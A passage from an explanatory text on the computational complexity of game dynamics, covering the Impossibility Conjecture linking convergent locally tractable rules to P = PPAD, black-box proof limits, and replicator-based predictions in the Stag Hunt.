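λ(3λ − 2) ≥ 0 and (3λ − 2)(λ − 1) ≥ 0,

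and between 0 and 1 both hold only at 0, 2/3 and 1. In larger two-player games there is one quadratic inequality for each option, and a computer can solve them all by sorting their roots.

With an efficient rule from the first family, one could therefore find an equilibrium of any game after a single step, by computing the direction of motion at any state and searching the line in that direction. P would then equal PPAD.

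An efficient rule from the second family would imply that NP = RP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. RP contains those that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, with no false "yes" and at least an even chance of detecting a true one. Deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in NP. With an efficient rule, one could decide this by picking a random state and searching for an equilibrium on the line along which the rule moves. If there is only one equilibrium, the rule moves straight towards it. If there are several, the blended motion almost certainly misses them all. When both hunters hunt stag with probability 1/3, for example, only the first moves, and no equilibrium has the second at 1/3.

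These two results depend on the geometry of their particular constructions. The next result applies to any rule whose next step and progress measure can both be computed efficiently. Each step of such a rule improves the measure until play reaches an equilibrium, so finding an equilibrium would belong to PLS, the class of search problems that ask for a point where step-by-step improvement stops. All of PPAD would then lie inside PLS. Since CLS is the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS, PPAD would equal CLS, which researchers also consider unlikely. Someone might still find an efficient rule whose progress measure nobody can compute efficiently.

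### The Impossibility Conjecture

Biggar and colleagues' Impossibility Conjecture is that if any locally tractable rule converges to equilibrium in all nondegenerate games, then P = PPAD. The 2019 version had P = NP instead. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the straight-line rule counts against the earlier version, because the rule would be efficient if equilibria were easy to compute, even if P ≠ NP.

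The conjecture does not follow from the hardness of finding equilibria. A rule whose steps are easy to compute may still need exponentially many of them to reach an equilibrium. Some systems with easily computed steps converge to points that are far harder to compute than Nash equilibria.

The proofs for the two families treat the rule as a *black box*, using only its next step at a few states and not how it computes that step. Biggar and colleagues showed why this approach probably cannot settle the conjecture. They imagine a contest between a prover limited to polynomial time and an adversary with unlimited computing power. The prover names states, and the adversary gives the next step from each under a supposedly convergent rule. The prover wins by finding an approximate equilibrium.

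The adversary answers with exponentially small steps of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic. The prover could have computed these without help, so they give it no new information. The adversary then presents a rule that converges and matches all the answers at the named states. The rule goes straight to an equilibrium except in tiny balls around those states, where it blends that motion with the Brown–von Neumann–Nash steps.

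Play could fail to converge only by circling among the balls. The target equilibrium would then lie almost exactly on a line through two points the prover already knew, and the prover could have found it by searching that line. So unless P = PPAD, the adversary wins on some games. A proof of the conjecture would probably have to use the fact that the rule comes from a short program, as well as the steps the rule produces.

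This result limits the methods of proof but is not evidence against the conjecture. According to Biggar and colleagues, the main evidence for the conjecture is that decades of searching have not produced an efficient convergent rule. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because most researchers were looking for rules that people might plausibly follow, while the conjecture covers every efficient rule, including implausible ones. The conjecture still appears to be open, because Soleymani and colleagues mention no proof or counterexample in their November 2026 discussion of this work.

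### Computation and information

Local tractability limits how long players can calculate, even if they know every payoff. Uncoupledness restricts only what a player knows about the others' payoffs, with no limit on calculation time.

In a game where each of two players has 100 options, the payoff table contains 20,000 numbers, and finding a best reply takes about 10,000 multiplications. A simple way to find an equilibrium is to test every pair of sets of options the players might use, one set for each player, but there are more than 10⁶⁰ pairs. Better methods are often fast, but no known method is fast in every game. A rule can therefore be continuous, need no memory and converge in every nondegenerate game, yet be useless even to fully informed players because they cannot compute its next step.

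Polynomial time is a standard for how the work of computing a rule grows across all games, so it cannot exclude a rule in one small game. It therefore does not explain why hunters would not follow the straight-line rule in the Stag Hunt, where the equilibria are easy to find by hand. Uncoupledness excludes the rule even there, as would a requirement that players move towards higher payoffs. Milionis and colleagues suspect that adding the payoff requirement would make finding a convergent rule even harder, at least as hard as any problem in NP.

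Biggar and colleagues conclude that game theorists should consider alternatives to Nash equilibrium as the prediction of play. They propose starting from the replicator equation and defining the meaning of a game by where the equation leads from each distribution of starting points. In the Stag Hunt, if all pairs of starting probabilities are equally likely, both hunters end up hunting hare about 74% of the time and stag about 26%. Under the best-response dynamic, they end up hunting stag only about 17% of the time. Because the result depends on the rule, the proposal still needs a reason to prefer one rule to another.
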